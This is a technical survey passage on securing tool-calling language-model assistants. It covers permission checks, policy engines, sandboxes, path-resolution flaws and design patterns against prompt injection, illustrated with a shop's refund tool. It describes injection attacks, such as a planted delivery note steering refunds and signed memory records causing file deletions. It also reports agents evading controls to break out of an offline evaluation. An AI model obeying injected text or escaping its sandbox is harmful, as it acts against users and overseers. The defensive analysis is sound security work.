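*LocalIntent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds these outcomes into an assistant for smart buildings. A request can lead to an immediate command, a lasting rule (such as turning on the lights whenever someone enters), a clarifying question, or a rejection. The model first decides whether the request describes a rule. A second call to the model then writes the rule or chooses among the other three outcomes. Finally, code checks the result against a register of the building's devices, their actions and the permitted settings. LocalIntent relies on prompts and this check, and does not use constrained decoding.

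The researchers tested four local models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on 54 rules and 101 other requests, of which 54 needed a command, 31 a clarification and 16 a rejection. They compared LocalIntent with a generic two-step prompt that used the same models and the same final check. The percentages combine the four models:

| Measure | Other requests, generic | Other requests, LocalIntent | Rules, generic | Rules, LocalIntent |
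|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right device and action (for rules, also the right sensor) | 39.6 | 53.2 | 26.4 | 80.6 |
| Right decision on whether to clarify (for rules, whether it is a rule) | 57.9 | 62.1 | 49.1 | 98.6 |
| Right action and settings (for rules, also the exact trigger) | 30.7 | 42.8 | 5.6 | 44.9 |

LocalIntent recognised rules almost perfectly but was much less reliable at deciding when to ask for clarification. Two of the models got better at that decision and the other two got worse. The rules were also an easier test in one respect, because all were clear and possible to carry out.

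In a separate run, the researchers let the model try again when its output failed the check, and gave it a description of the error. This corrected the action or settings in a net 27 cases, but the number of correct decisions about whether to ask for clarification stayed the same. This makes sense because the check can find a missing setting but can't detect when the model guessed instead of asking a question it should have asked.

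The final check accepted 511 of LocalIntent's 620 outputs, but 277 of those, or 54%, differed from the reference answer on at least one measure. They passed even though the check had data on every device in the building, which an ordinary schema lacks. The prompts contained examples similar to some of the test requests, so the results would probably be worse with unfamiliar wording.

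## Can permission checks stop what the model lets through?

A permission check can stop any call the caller isn't allowed to make, such as a refund on another customer's order. This holds whether the customer lied, a delivery note misled the model, or the model got a digit wrong. But it lets through harmful calls the caller is allowed to make, and it enforces only the rules somebody wrote.

### Identity, roles and attributes

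*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *authentication*, which establishes who is making a request, from *authorization*, which decides whether that caller may perform the requested action. People often confuse the two. A customer who logs in is authenticated, but that doesn't mean she is authorized to receive a refund.

*Role-based access control* attaches permissions to roles. The shop can use it to let employees call `query_sales` and keep customers out. It can't express the rule that customers may refund only their own orders, because all customers have the same role. *Attribute-based* rules also consider facts about the caller, the object, the action and the circumstances, such as who placed an order and what they paid. The shop's refund rule needs both:

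```python
def may_refund(caller, order, amount):
    if not 0 < amount <= order.paid - order.refunded:
        return False
    if caller.role == "employee":
        return True
    return caller.role == "customer" and order.customer_id == caller.id
```

The backend takes `caller` from the login session and `order` from the database. The model supplies only the order number and the amount. The check returns `False` for any other role, so a role the programmer forgot has no access.

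A small coding mistake can let an invalid value through a check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes an early version of a payment-checking tool that compared the amount with a limit. The special value NaN ("not a number") got through because every ordering comparison with NaN is false. The rule above requires the amount to lie within a range, so NaN fails it.

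*Least privilege* means giving each user, program and function only the rights it needs. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for developers, applies this principle to language-model applications in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. One violation it describes is an extension that only needs to read a database but connects with an account that can also change and delete records. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of top risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

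### How a shared account creates a confused deputy

Suppose the shop's backend forwards calls to a separate order service through a single service account, which can refund any order because it has to serve every customer and employee. If nobody has written the refund rule, customer 5 can get a refund on order 1048, which belongs to customer 6, because the order service checks the service account's permissions instead of customer 5's. The assistant's account needs every right that any of its users needs, so each user can act with the rights of all the others. OWASP lists this kind of generic, highly privileged identity as a fault and recommends executing each call in the context of the specific user.

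To do this, the shop's login server gives customer 5 a *token*, a short-lived signed statement of who she is. The backend keeps the token out of the prompt and attaches it to each call. The order service verifies the signature, reads the customer number from the token and applies `may_refund`. As with SQL rewriting, a false claim to the model doesn't change whose permissions the service checks.

| Caller and proposed refund | Shared account, no refund rule | Caller's own token and refund rule |
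|---|---|---|
| Customer 5, her own order | Paid | Paid |
| Customer 5, customer 6's order | Paid | Refused |
| Employee, attacker's order named in a delivery note | Paid | Paid |

The last row is the attack from the delivery note. The employee may refund any order, so using her identity doesn't stop it. A narrower token would help. When she opens a complaint about order 1047, the backend could issue one that permits refunds on that order only. This works if the shop knows which order she is dealing with before the model reads any notes.

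Per-user tokens also work only within the shop's own systems. The payment provider probably recognizes only the shop, not its individual users, so the last request has to use the shop's key. The backend must apply the refund rule immediately before sending that request, because the provider can't apply it.

### Where the check has to run

The check belongs on the shop's server, since customers control their own phones. But if the check runs in the same program as the model's tools, an attacker who takes over that program through one of the tools can also switch off the check. *aiAuthZ* puts the decision in a separate *trust domain*, here a gateway machine for which the assistant has no credentials. The assistant sends each proposed call to the gateway but can't read or change the rules.

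Separation helps only if every call goes through the gateway. In tests with two agent programs, the model carried out the sensitive action with the programs' built-in tools for commands, files and web access, and never contacted the gateway. A developer can disable those tools or block all network traffic except to the gateway. The strongest remedy in the paper is to keep passwords and keys on the gateway, which adds them to a call only after approving it. A call that bypasses the gateway then has no password or key.

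The gateway also has to verify who sent each message, so it requires a signature made with the user's secret key and rejects repeated or outdated messages. In a test on nine reconstructed incidents, the full system blocked all nine, while a version that checked arguments but not identity blocked four. In the five it missed, somebody posed as the owner and used a function the owner was allowed to use. A website where each customer has a separate login session already gets most of this protection. Signatures on individual messages matter more in a shared chat channel, where several people write to one assistant.

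Permission checks depend on sound authentication, because someone who steals an employee's login gets the employee's permissions. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) aims to stop a hijacked assistant from exceeding the authority a user gave it, but notes that this requires the system to identify its components correctly.

Checking the user's identity gives no protection when an injected instruction acts with that user's rights. In a banking test, the *aiAuthZ* gateway's rules on call arguments, chiefly a list of known payees, blocked all seven payments and account changes that the attacker wanted. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% for both models. No attack fully succeeded even without the gateway, so in this small test it made the assistant less useful without lowering the attack success rate.

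### Hiding functions from the model

The backend can apply role-based rules before the model writes anything by leaving functions the caller may not use out of the prompt. A customer's prompt would then describe three of the shop's four functions and omit `query_sales`. A developer might instead list all four and tell the model which ones the caller may use.

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared these approaches using a catalogue of 507 functions and 200 requests designed to make a model choose a function outside its permitted area. In one request, for example, someone claiming to be a finance chief told an analytics assistant to override the access controls and issue an urgent refund. Each prompt described between 71 and 182 functions.

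| Model | All functions, no rule (%) | All functions, allowed ones listed in the prompt (%) | Forbidden functions hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.5 | 37.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5 | 11.5 | 0 |

The percentages show how often the model chose a forbidden function. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeat these figures but attribute the range from 48.5% to 68.5% to control by prompt alone. In the original experiment, the models in that condition had no guidance. Uppala makes this mistake easy by writing in the abstract that the models were instructed not to use these functions. With rules in the prompt, the range was 4.0% to 37.0%.

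Even those rates may be higher than in normal use, because the models could not decline to call a function. The zeros come from a proxy, a program between the model and the functions, so they don't depend on the models or on how many requests Uppala tried. The proxy removes the descriptions of forbidden functions, then checks the function name again when a call arrives. If the model invents the name of a hidden function or copies it from hostile text, the proxy rejects the call.

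Hiding functions from a model can change how well it handles legitimate requests. In a test where models were free to call a function or not, hiding the disallowed functions instead of listing the allowed ones in the prompt raised Llama's success on 140 legitimate requests from 77.9% to 82.1%, but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. The proxy blocked none of the legitimate calls, so the different list of functions must have affected Qwen's choices. A shop with a fine-tuned front-end model should test it with each role's list of functions.

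Uppala also tried 100 requests that none of the permitted functions could serve. With the forbidden functions hidden, Qwen made no call for 86% of the requests, but Llama for only 29%. For the other 71%, Llama called a permitted function that didn't fit. A customer who asks for sales figures might set off an unwanted `list_orders` call, or a more harmful one.

The proxy checks which function is called but not the arguments, so it would let customer 5 refund customer 6's order. Mellafe Zuvic examined three widely used toolkits, LangChain, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects models to a payment service. All three let developers limit which functions a model can call, but none checked by default whether the values in a call were authorized. In a simulated shop, LangChain accepted a prepared call that redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic's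 checker refused the same call because the new account was not on the merchant's list.

This gap matters more with cheap models. In a related test of 27 models, the twelve low-cost models attempted the attacker's call in 60% of cases on average, compared with 19% for the fifteen flagship models. Developers who choose a small model to save money should expect more bad calls to reach the backend.

### Can a model make the decision?

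The shop could use a language model to decide whether to allow each call, or it could use a *policy engine*, a program that applies written rules to structured facts and always gives the same answer for the same input. OpenFGA and Cedar are open-source examples. OpenFGA derives permissions from relationships, such as a user's ownership of a document.

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tested models on this decision using Spider and a similar collection of database questions, BIRD. They gave each database four roles with different access to its tables and columns. A model had to refuse if a question needed data that the role couldn't see, and otherwise write the query. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, gave these results:

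| Method | Spider: forbidden requests refused (%) | Spider: refusals that were correct (%) | BIRD: forbidden requests refused (%) | BIRD: refusals that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model decides and writes the query | 56.1 | 64.2 | 61.3 | 50.2 |
| A second model step checks the query | 84.2 | 90.9 | 86.9 | 76.9 |
| Model fine-tuned on Spider | 92.9 | 93.6 | 80.7 | 56.2 |

A separate check helped on both collections. Fine-tuning worked best on databases like those in the training data, but the benefit mostly disappeared on BIRD, where nearly half of the refusals were wrong. Longer policies also caused more errors. When GPT-4o mini both wrote and checked the queries, a score combining the two kinds of error fell from 0.90 for short policies to 0.69 for long ones.

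Klisura and colleagues obtained the correct answers from a simple program that compared the tables and columns in a query with the role's permissions. A developer could use that program for the check instead of the models, because the check happens after a model has written the query, when all the program's inputs are available.

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, make the comparison with real policy engines. Their benchmark, AuthorizationPairs, includes 1,215 test requests taken from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar. The models received the policy, the request and the relevant facts, and the engines supplied the correct answers.

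| Decider | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Permitted requests approved (of 767) | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 261 | 656 | 69.4 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 12 | 588 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 1 | 757 | 99.1 |

Qwen3.5 9B approved more than half of the forbidden requests. The 27B version made ten false denials and one wrong approval, in which it let a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it. The larger model also wrote out its reasoning before answering, while the smaller one didn't, so size alone doesn't explain the gap.

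Safeguard, a 20-billion-parameter model that OpenAI built for applying written policies, rarely approved a forbidden request but falsely denied 174 permitted ones. False denials can also harm security because, as Jing and colleagues point out, frustrated users may switch off a check or grant broader permissions. Requiring approval from both Qwen3.5 27B and Safeguard removed the last wrong approval but let through only 586 of the 767 permitted requests.

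The rest of the benchmark describes permissions in ordinary language. Each of its fifty scenarios has one operation in four versions, two permitted and two forbidden, so always approving or always refusing gets half the answers wrong. For instance, a refund might be permitted while a colleague's delegation is active but forbidden once the delegation is withdrawn. Qwen3.5 27B and Safeguard got all 160 test cases right. Qwen3Guard, which checks only for harmful content, approved 72 of the 80 forbidden operations.

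When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5 9B for a detailed review in these scenarios, its output was unusable in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases, depending on the run. The system treated unusable outputs as denials, so it blocked nearly every forbidden operation and looked secure, but it completed only 10 to 13 of the 80 permitted ones.

Constrained decoding with a JSON schema made every decision a usable "allow" or "deny", but not always the correct one. The model then completed 68 or 69 permitted operations but allowed up to 6 forbidden ones. The larger model, using the same format but without written reasoning this time, allowed no forbidden operations but still refused 5 or 6 permitted ones.

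The answers also changed between runs. With a plain request for a decision, Qwen3.5 9B allowed 3 forbidden operations in one run, none in another and 14 in a third, on identical inputs. A policy engine gives the same answer to the same input every time. Its score on the OpenFGA and Cedar requests is perfect by definition because its own answers are the reference, so the score doesn't show that the policies match what their owners wanted.

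A model might still be useful when the only evidence of permission is in prose, such as a manager's email saying that a colleague may issue refunds until Friday. The shop can avoid needing a model for this by having the manager enter the name and end date in a form. Jing and colleagues similarly turned their scenarios into structured facts and rules, and two ordinary programs then reproduced the experts' answer in 198 of 200 cases. In the other two, the facts were ambiguous about who had issued an approval.

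### Signed records and limited tokens

A correct permission check can still allow an action that an attacker wants. Leong (2026) showed this in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, which tested a file-management assistant in 1,350 trials on a real directory of files. The trials used GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all far larger than a typical front-end model. The figures here come from the version of October 20, 2026, which corrects and withdraws several claims in the first version.

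The system had two controls outside the model. Each record in the assistant's memory needed a valid signature, made with a secret key, before it could enter the prompt. Deleting a file required a token limited to one folder. The system issued this token before calling the model and never showed it to the model.

| What Leong tested | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged, altered, outdated, reused or unsigned memory records | 750 | All rejected before any model call |
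| Signed hostile record, no token | 150 | No deletion |
| Signed hostile record, target outside the token's folder | 108 | No deletion |
| Signed hostile record, target inside the token's folder | 42 | Deletion in 31 |
| Legitimate deletion inside the folder | 150 | Deletion in 120 |
| Legitimate request that needed no deletion | 150 | At least one tool call in 146 |

The token check refused all 83 attempts to delete something outside the permitted folder, which is the most relevant result. No file outside a token's folder disappeared in any of the 1,350 trials, but that total makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because 750 trials ended before a model could propose anything and the system issued a token in only 300.

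These results show whether the code works as designed, but they don't estimate how well it would resist a determined attacker. An attack success rate is useful for a language model because its answer to the same attack can vary. A signature check that rejects a record signed with the wrong key will reject that record every time, so repeating the test 750 times adds almost nothing. The code could still have a flaw in a case that nobody tried. Leong's hostile requests came from sixteen prepared texts, and no attacker studied the code and adapted. The tests also left out stolen keys and files that change between the check and the deletion.

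Such tests are still good at finding mistakes. In 34 of the 83 attempts, the path pointed to a link inside the permitted folder that led outside it. An earlier version of the check compared only the text of the path and would have allowed all 34. The corrected version follows the link first. A separate set of tests showed that the system accepted a memory record dated ten minutes in the future, because the code calculated a negative age and treated the record as fresh.

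Both checks worked correctly in the 31 deletions, yet the user lost files she had not asked to delete. A legitimate part of the system had signed a record that contained an attacker's instruction, so the signature was valid. The instruction named a file in the permitted folder, so the token was valid too.

The shop would face the same problem if its assistant saved a summary of a delivery note in memory and signed it. The signature would prove that the assistant wrote the record, but the record may still contain an instruction from the note. Signing memory also doesn't protect against hostile text in a function's result.

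Making the assistant more capable didn't reduce successful attacks. Claude had failed many legitimate deletions because a length limit cut its answers short. With a higher limit, successful legitimate deletions across the three models rose from 120 to 144 of 150, but the deletions the attacker wanted also rose, from 31 to 36 of 42.

### Missing and overbroad rules

A permission check can also fail because its rules are wrong or incomplete. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) present a policy language with a checker whose core they proved correct in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proofs cover how the checker applies a policy, but if the policy lacks a requirement, "the monitor cannot enforce the missing rule".

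Their own policy had such a gap. The task was to take a confidential report, extract its public fields and send them once to a colleague named Alice. The rules required the content to be public and to go to Alice's address, but they didn't require it to come from that report, so an assistant could have sent Alice unrelated public text. When the researchers replayed calls recorded from earlier model runs, the policy accepted five that broke the intended rule. After they added a rule about the content's origin, the policy rejected all five and still allowed all six legitimate ways to complete the task.

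Widening a permission can make a checker block a request it should allow and also allow one it should block. Suppose an assistant may delete file B once and file A once, and the checker goes through these permissions in that order and uses the first that fits. A developer then widens the permission for B to cover either file. If the assistant deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B. It could also delete A a second time if someone restored the file in between. Reviewing each permission separately wouldn't reveal either problem.

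Shivakumar and colleagues also made 67 systematic changes to policies. Five changes allowed something forbidden, 22 blocked legitimate work and two did both. Most of the others did not change the result. Users tend to complain when a rule blocks their work but not when it allows too much, so an overly permissive rule can stay in place until somebody exploits it.

The facts a rule refers to can also be wrong. A policy might require software to remove personal fields before sharing a record. If somebody reclassifies the email address as an ordinary field, the software will share it, even though the policy's text hasn't changed. Lee and Lee tested 90 changes to a data-sharing agreement, six of which only reclassified a field. All six changed what the agreement allowed, but a tool that compared the old and new policy texts flagged none of the six. SQL rewriting can fail in the same way when someone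 forgets a table.

Language models can draft rules, but the drafts need the same scrutiny. In *Reparo* (2026), model-written policies produced the expected decision 98% to 99.6% of the time in OpenFGA, but only 76% to 80% of the time in Rego, another policy language.

The shop's `may_refund` limits the refund on each order but not the total across orders, so an employee's assistant could refund hundreds of orders in an afternoon and every call would pass. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting the combined effect of many calls one of the main unsolved problems in this field. For refunds, a reasonable start would be a daily limit for each employee, with a manager's approval needed above it.

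The rule can also fail when two calls arrive together. If both check the database before either refund is recorded, neither check shows an earlier refund, and the shop pays twice. The backend can prevent this by checking the order and reserving the refund in one database transaction, before it contacts the payment provider. Agenra likewise uses up a permission before the action starts, and the permission stays used even if the action fails.

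A programmer can test all of these rules without a language model. The tests call `may_refund` directly with another customer's order, an unknown role, a negative amount, NaN and two simultaneous requests. The shop can rerun them in seconds whenever it changes a rule, and doesn't need to when it replaces the model.

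## What can a sandbox contain?

The `may_refund` check runs only before a refund starts, which is enough because the backend then sends the payment provider one fixed request. SQL is harder to predict. A permission check can confirm that an employee may use `query_sales`, but the model's query might still delete a table or keep the server busy for an hour.

A sandbox restricts a tool while it runs. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, part of the manual for the coding assistant Claude Code, explains that permissions apply before a tool runs, and the operating system then restricts which files and network addresses the running command can use.

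*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) expresses such limits as four conditions on *P*, a running program together with every program it starts:

- writes(*P*) ⊆ *W*: it can change files only in the folder *W*.
- reads(*P*) ⊆ *W* ∪ *R*: it can read only those files and a read-only set *R*.
- net(*P*) = ∅: it can't use the network.
- wall(*P*) ≤ *T*: it has to finish within the time *T*.

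For the shop's query tool, *W* could be an empty temporary folder and *R* the tool's own program files. The third condition needs an exception for the database connection. None of the conditions depends on who asked for the query or why, so a sandbox allows both harmful and useful queries if they stay within the limits.

### Limits for the query tool

| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves open |
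|---|---|---|
| Read-only database role | Changing prices, deleting tables | Reading anything the role may read |
| Time and memory limits | One query that occupies the server | Many short queries |
| Row cap | Copying a whole table at once | Copying it in parts |
| File limits | Reading keys, overwriting programs | Misuse of files in the permitted folder |
| Separate process without other passwords | Spread to the rest of the backend | Whatever the database does for the tool |
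| Outbound network allowlist | Sending results to a stranger's server | Sending them through a permitted service |

The database role, which is the account the tool connects with, matters most. The database rejects any operation the account lacks permission for. The shop can create a role that can read the sales tables and do nothing else.

Developers often inspect the SQL instead and reject dangerous statements, which is easy to get wrong. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a security bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, describes a PostgreSQL query tool whose list of forbidden SQL was incomplete, so a crafted query could change data that the tool was supposed only to read. *MCP Servers for SQL* (Vivek, 2026), a blog post by the founder of a company that sells database software, cites tests that found ways around read-only restrictions in 14 such tools. AWS considers a database role with minimal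 rights the strongest control, because it works "regardless of what SQL reaches it".

PostgreSQL also has a setting that makes new transactions read-only by default. Microsoft's *Client Connection Defaults / Statement Behavior* lists the setting as initially off. A session can turn it off, so it guards against accidents better than against attacks.

A row cap limits the size of the result but not the work needed to produce it. The query mentioned earlier, which combined two tables of 13.8 million rows each, produces about 190 trillion pairs even if it returns only their total. A row cap also only slows down copying, since somebody could copy 40,000 orders in 80 queries with a cap of 500 rows. Magebit warns that *magento2-mcp-db-tools*, its query tool for real online shops, gives bulk read access to the shop's live database, even though it runs one read-only query at a time. The shop can reduce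 this risk by limiting what data the role can read.

A query must not be able to change its own time limit. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) examined Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL, which wrapped every query in a read-only transaction. The server accepted several SQL statements at once, so the first could end the transaction and the next could write. A restricted role would have stopped the write, but not a second attack, in which the query cut its session's time limit to one millisecond. Users shared the database connection, so other people's queries then failed too. The corrected version accepts one statement per call and closes the connection afterwards. A separate program that stops overlong queries from outside the session would also have enforced a limit that the query couldn't change.

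Process isolation stops an attacker who takes over the query tool from reaching the rest of the backend. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, limits its code-running tool to 30 to 60 seconds of processor time and, by default, 256 megabytes of memory. The framework gives the tool a temporary folder, deletes the folder after each run, and blocks network access unless the developer permits it.

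But the database usually runs as a separate program, outside this boundary. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) describes a second flaw in the same query tool. In read-only mode, a query could make the database run operating-system commands on its own server if the role had administrator rights or the right to run programs. A sandbox around the query tool would not have stopped those commands, because the database ran them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that a sandbox is effective only if all relevant effects pass through it. The role should also lack the right to read files on the database server, as the news site Forkast advises in its report on a flaw in another PostgreSQL tool.

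A process sandbox helps more when the database engine has no separate server. Jewell's *How NOT to use DuckDB* describes how developers added such an engine to Grafana, a program for displaying data. Queries could then read files and run commands on Grafana's machine. The flaw got a severity score of 9.9 out of 10, although only two customers had switched the feature on and the logs showed no sign of an attack. A sandbox around the engine would have limited which files queries could read and which commands they could run.

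### Why checking a file path as text fails

Suppose the query tool can save its results in the folder `/shop/reports` and open them again later. Before opening a file, its code checks that the requested path starts with `/shop/reports`. All four of these paths pass:

| Requested path | Where it leads |
|---|---|
| `/shop/reports/november.csv` | A saved report |
| `/shop/reports-staff/pay.csv` | Another folder whose name begins the same way |
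| `/shop/reports/../keys/payment.txt` | The shop's payment key, because `..` means "go up one folder" |
| `/shop/reports/latest.csv` | The payment key, through a symbolic link |

A better text check can reject the second and third paths by comparing whole folder names and working out where each `..` leads, but it can't reject the fourth. A *symbolic link* is a file that sends the operating system to another location, which is recorded on the disk, not in the path. The string `/shop/reports/latest.csv` is the same whether `latest.csv` is a report or a link to the payment key. An attacker needs some way to put the link there, such as another tool that unpacks uploaded archives into the folder.

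These mistakes occur in practice. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites two flaws in the reference MCP server for file access. One let requests reach folders with names similar to the permitted folder's, and the other let them follow symbolic links out of the permitted folder.

The remedy is to *resolve* the path first, by following every link and `..` to the real location, and then compare that location with the permitted folder. The corrected token check in Leong's trials did this. A gap remains if somebody replaces an ordinary file with a link after the check but before the tool opens it. An operating-system sandbox closes this gap because it applies its rule to the file the program actually reaches, at the moment the program opens it.

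### Tools that reach beyond their declared scope

Huang and colleagues looked for this problem in MCP servers that run on the user's computer. The user approves a call after seeing its arguments, but the server usually runs with all of the user's file permissions, so approval doesn't limit which files the server can open.

One of their examples is Anthropic's server for Git, a program that tracks changes to a project's files. One function added files to the next set of changes, and another displayed those changes. The first didn't check whether the files belonged to the project, so an attacker who could influence its file list could add the user's private login key. The second function would then return the key's contents to the model. Both calls were routine operations on a project the user had chosen. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

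The researchers catalogued 21,097 servers from nine registries and classified the 4,806 that they could install and run. Of those, 787 (16.4%) could handle files although their category had nothing to do with file access. Some of this access is legitimate, such as when a memory tool saves files, so 16.4% is not a rate of violations.

To confirm violations, the researchers planted fake credentials outside the folders each tool should need, then ran three tests. The attack had to succeed without a sandbox, an ordinary call had to work inside the sandbox, and the same attack had to fail inside it. They confirmed 150 cases this way. In 136 of them the tool returned the planted credentials, and in the other 14 there was different evidence, such as a changed file. A plain file path was enough for the attack in 144 cases. Only 38 cases involved bypassing an existing check, so most of the tools apparently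 had none.

The sandbox blocked all 150 attacks, but the researchers counted only cases where it did, so the result can't show how often sandboxes fail. It does show that for many real tools there are file limits that stop an attack and still let an ordinary call through. Each case pairs a tool with a set of limits, so dividing the 150 cases by 21,097 servers gives no meaningful rate. A language model drafted the limits, and the researchers did not measure how accurate they were. Some may have been too strict, which would make legitimate access look like a violation.

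The study gives the shop a reason to run any downloaded query tool in an operating-system sandbox, even if the developer says the tool checks paths.

### Gaps in the boundary

The query tool needs to reach only the database, so the shop can block every other network address. Other tools may need a few websites, so the developer writes an *allowlist* of permitted names. A website's name has the same weakness as a file path, because both are text that points to something else. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, from the manual for its coding assistant Codex, describes a check that blocks a permitted name if it leads to an address inside the private network. The name's owner may change the address after the check, and OpenAI says its protection reduces but does not eliminate this risk.

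Claude Code's allowlist checks only the requested domain name, not the contents of the encrypted connection, so a program can sometimes request a permitted domain and reach a different site hosted by the same provider. Anthropic also warns against permitting broad domains such as github.com, which an attacker can use to get data out.

Default settings can leave gaps too. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole computer unless the user restricts access. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code displays a warning and runs the commands without it, though an administrator can set it to stop instead. The shop's query tool should refuse to run if its sandbox can't start. Before each release, the shop can also test that the tool fails when it tries to read the payment key, change an order or contact an outside server.

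A sandbox may also cover only part of an application. *The Web-CLI* (Gowda, 2026) describes tools that run in a browser with no network access of their own and only temporary files in memory. The web page around such a tool can still open a network connection. Similarly, the shop's query tool may be offline, but its results go back to the backend. If the model reads those results, a hostile note can still make it send them out through `send_message`.

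In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to keep a cybersecurity evaluation off the internet and broke into outside systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents could run code, and they kept trying new approaches for days. A small translator without code execution writes a function call and stops. It can't scan a network, or learn from a failed attempt if the application starts each request afresh. A person would have to keep rewording the request. `query_sales` weakens this protection because it accepts SQL, which is code. The translator is unlikely to discover a flaw in the database, but it can pass on a query that exploits one.

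### Tools whose purpose is an outside effect

The shop can isolate `query_sales` almost completely because the employee only wants an answer. `refund_order` has to move money, so its sandbox must allow a connection to the payment provider, which makes every refund that the shop's key allows possible. The requests to refund 18 euros for order 1047 and 200 euros for the attacker's order go to the same address, over the same kind of encrypted connection, with the same key. They differ only in the order number and the amount, and a sandbox that examined those values would be acting as a permission check.

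Some isolation is still worthwhile. The refund process can have access only to the payment provider, with a key that can issue refunds but can't change the account that receives the shop's income. An attacker who took over the process could still issue refunds, but couldn't send customer data elsewhere or redirect the shop's earnings. Simulating the payment provider would prevent those refunds, and is useful for testing, but customers wouldn't get their money.

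`send_message` has the same problem. The sandbox can restrict it to the shop's mail server, but that server will send threats as well as delivery updates. Once someone has read a message, the shop can't undo its effect the way it can delete a temporary folder after a bad query.

*Sandlock* (2026) recommends dividing a task into stages so that no stage both reads untrusted content and has network access. This could keep a delivery note from influencing a message, but the stage with network access still has to send something. Codex can ask for the user's approval before a call to an outside service if the tool's developer has declared that the tool has side effects, but a careless or hostile developer may omit or falsify that declaration.

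## Which designs leave the small model no security decision to make?

The planted delivery note works because the model picks the order number after reading the note, and the backend then accepts any order the employee is allowed to refund. A safer design has the model pick the order before it reads any text an attacker could have written, or has code check the model's choice against data the attacker can't write.

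In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six patterns based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose assistant can meet this standard with the current kind of language model, so they designed each pattern to exclude some tasks. Four of the six suit a front-end model particularly well.

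### Four patterns for a translator

An **action selector** turns a request into one or more predefined calls and never sees what they return. This is the same design as the pure translator, so the user's own message can still mislead it. The developer also has to foresee every action. In a case study of a customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a strict version that compares each message with a list of approved requests. This version would reject unanticipated legitimate requests. Clever wording might produce the wrong match, but every request on the list should be safe to execute.

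In **plan-then-execute**, the model lists its calls before it reads any results, and code runs that list. For the employee's refund, the plan would be `list_orders` followed by `refund_order`, with the order number left blank. Text in the delivery note can no longer add a call to `send_message`, but it can still influence which order number is filled in. Calls that look harmless individually can also do damage together. An assistant that plans only to find and move files could move private ones to a public drive.

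In the **dual model** pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans and proposes calls but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model with no tools reads that text. When the quarantined model finds an order number, code stores it in a variable, and the privileged model can write `refund_order($ORDER, 18)` without seeing the value. Instructions in the note therefore can't reach the model that proposes calls, but they can still make the quarantined model return 2210 as the order number.

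Code can limit that damage by restricting what the quarantined model may return. If the model reads one complaint at a time and may answer only yes or no to "Does this customer report a broken item?", a malicious complaint can at worst cause the model to misclassify that complaint.

**Context minimisation** removes the user's message from the prompt once the model has translated it. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount. The model turns the message into a database query, the application deletes the message, and the model then writes its reply from the results alone. This protects the reply from the instruction, but not the query, which the model wrote while the instruction was still in the prompt. Any hostile text in the results also reaches the model.

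### Closed lists for every field

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes a stricter translator for systems in which written rules make the decisions. Its example system answers questions about university admission. The model fills in three fields: the operation, the degree programme and the applicant. If every value is on a closed list, code runs the request and the rules decide whether the applicant gets in. Otherwise, the code returns a refusal that names the faulty field, such as "unknown programme".

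The shop could use the customer's own order numbers as such a list, and a request for order 1048 would then fail with "unknown order". Free SQL can't provide this protection, because a valid query may still access the wrong data.

Closed lists have a milder version of the same problem, because the model can still pick the wrong item. Handschuh and colleagues suggest translating the API call back into plain language and showing it to the user. The shop's code could fill in a sentence such as "Refund €18 for the blue mug in order 1047?" with details from the database.

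In a related pattern from the same catalogue, code supplies the facts in the model's reply. The model writes the words before and after a gap, code inserts the amount, and a rule rejects any of the model's wording that contains a digit. The evidence comes from a weaker version, in which an 8-billion-parameter model wrote civil-protection alerts around facts supplied by code. All the facts appeared word for word in 99% of 120 alerts, compared with 45% when the same model translated freely.

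### When the model writes the rules

These patterns work when the catalogue is small and the developer knows the tasks in advance. For more varied tasks, several systems have a model write new restrictions for each request, and code then enforces them.

In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model writes a short program from the user's request alone. For the employee's refund it might look like this:

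```python
orders = list_orders()
order_id = ask_model("Which is Ms Weber's latest order?", orders)
refund_order(order_id, 18)
```

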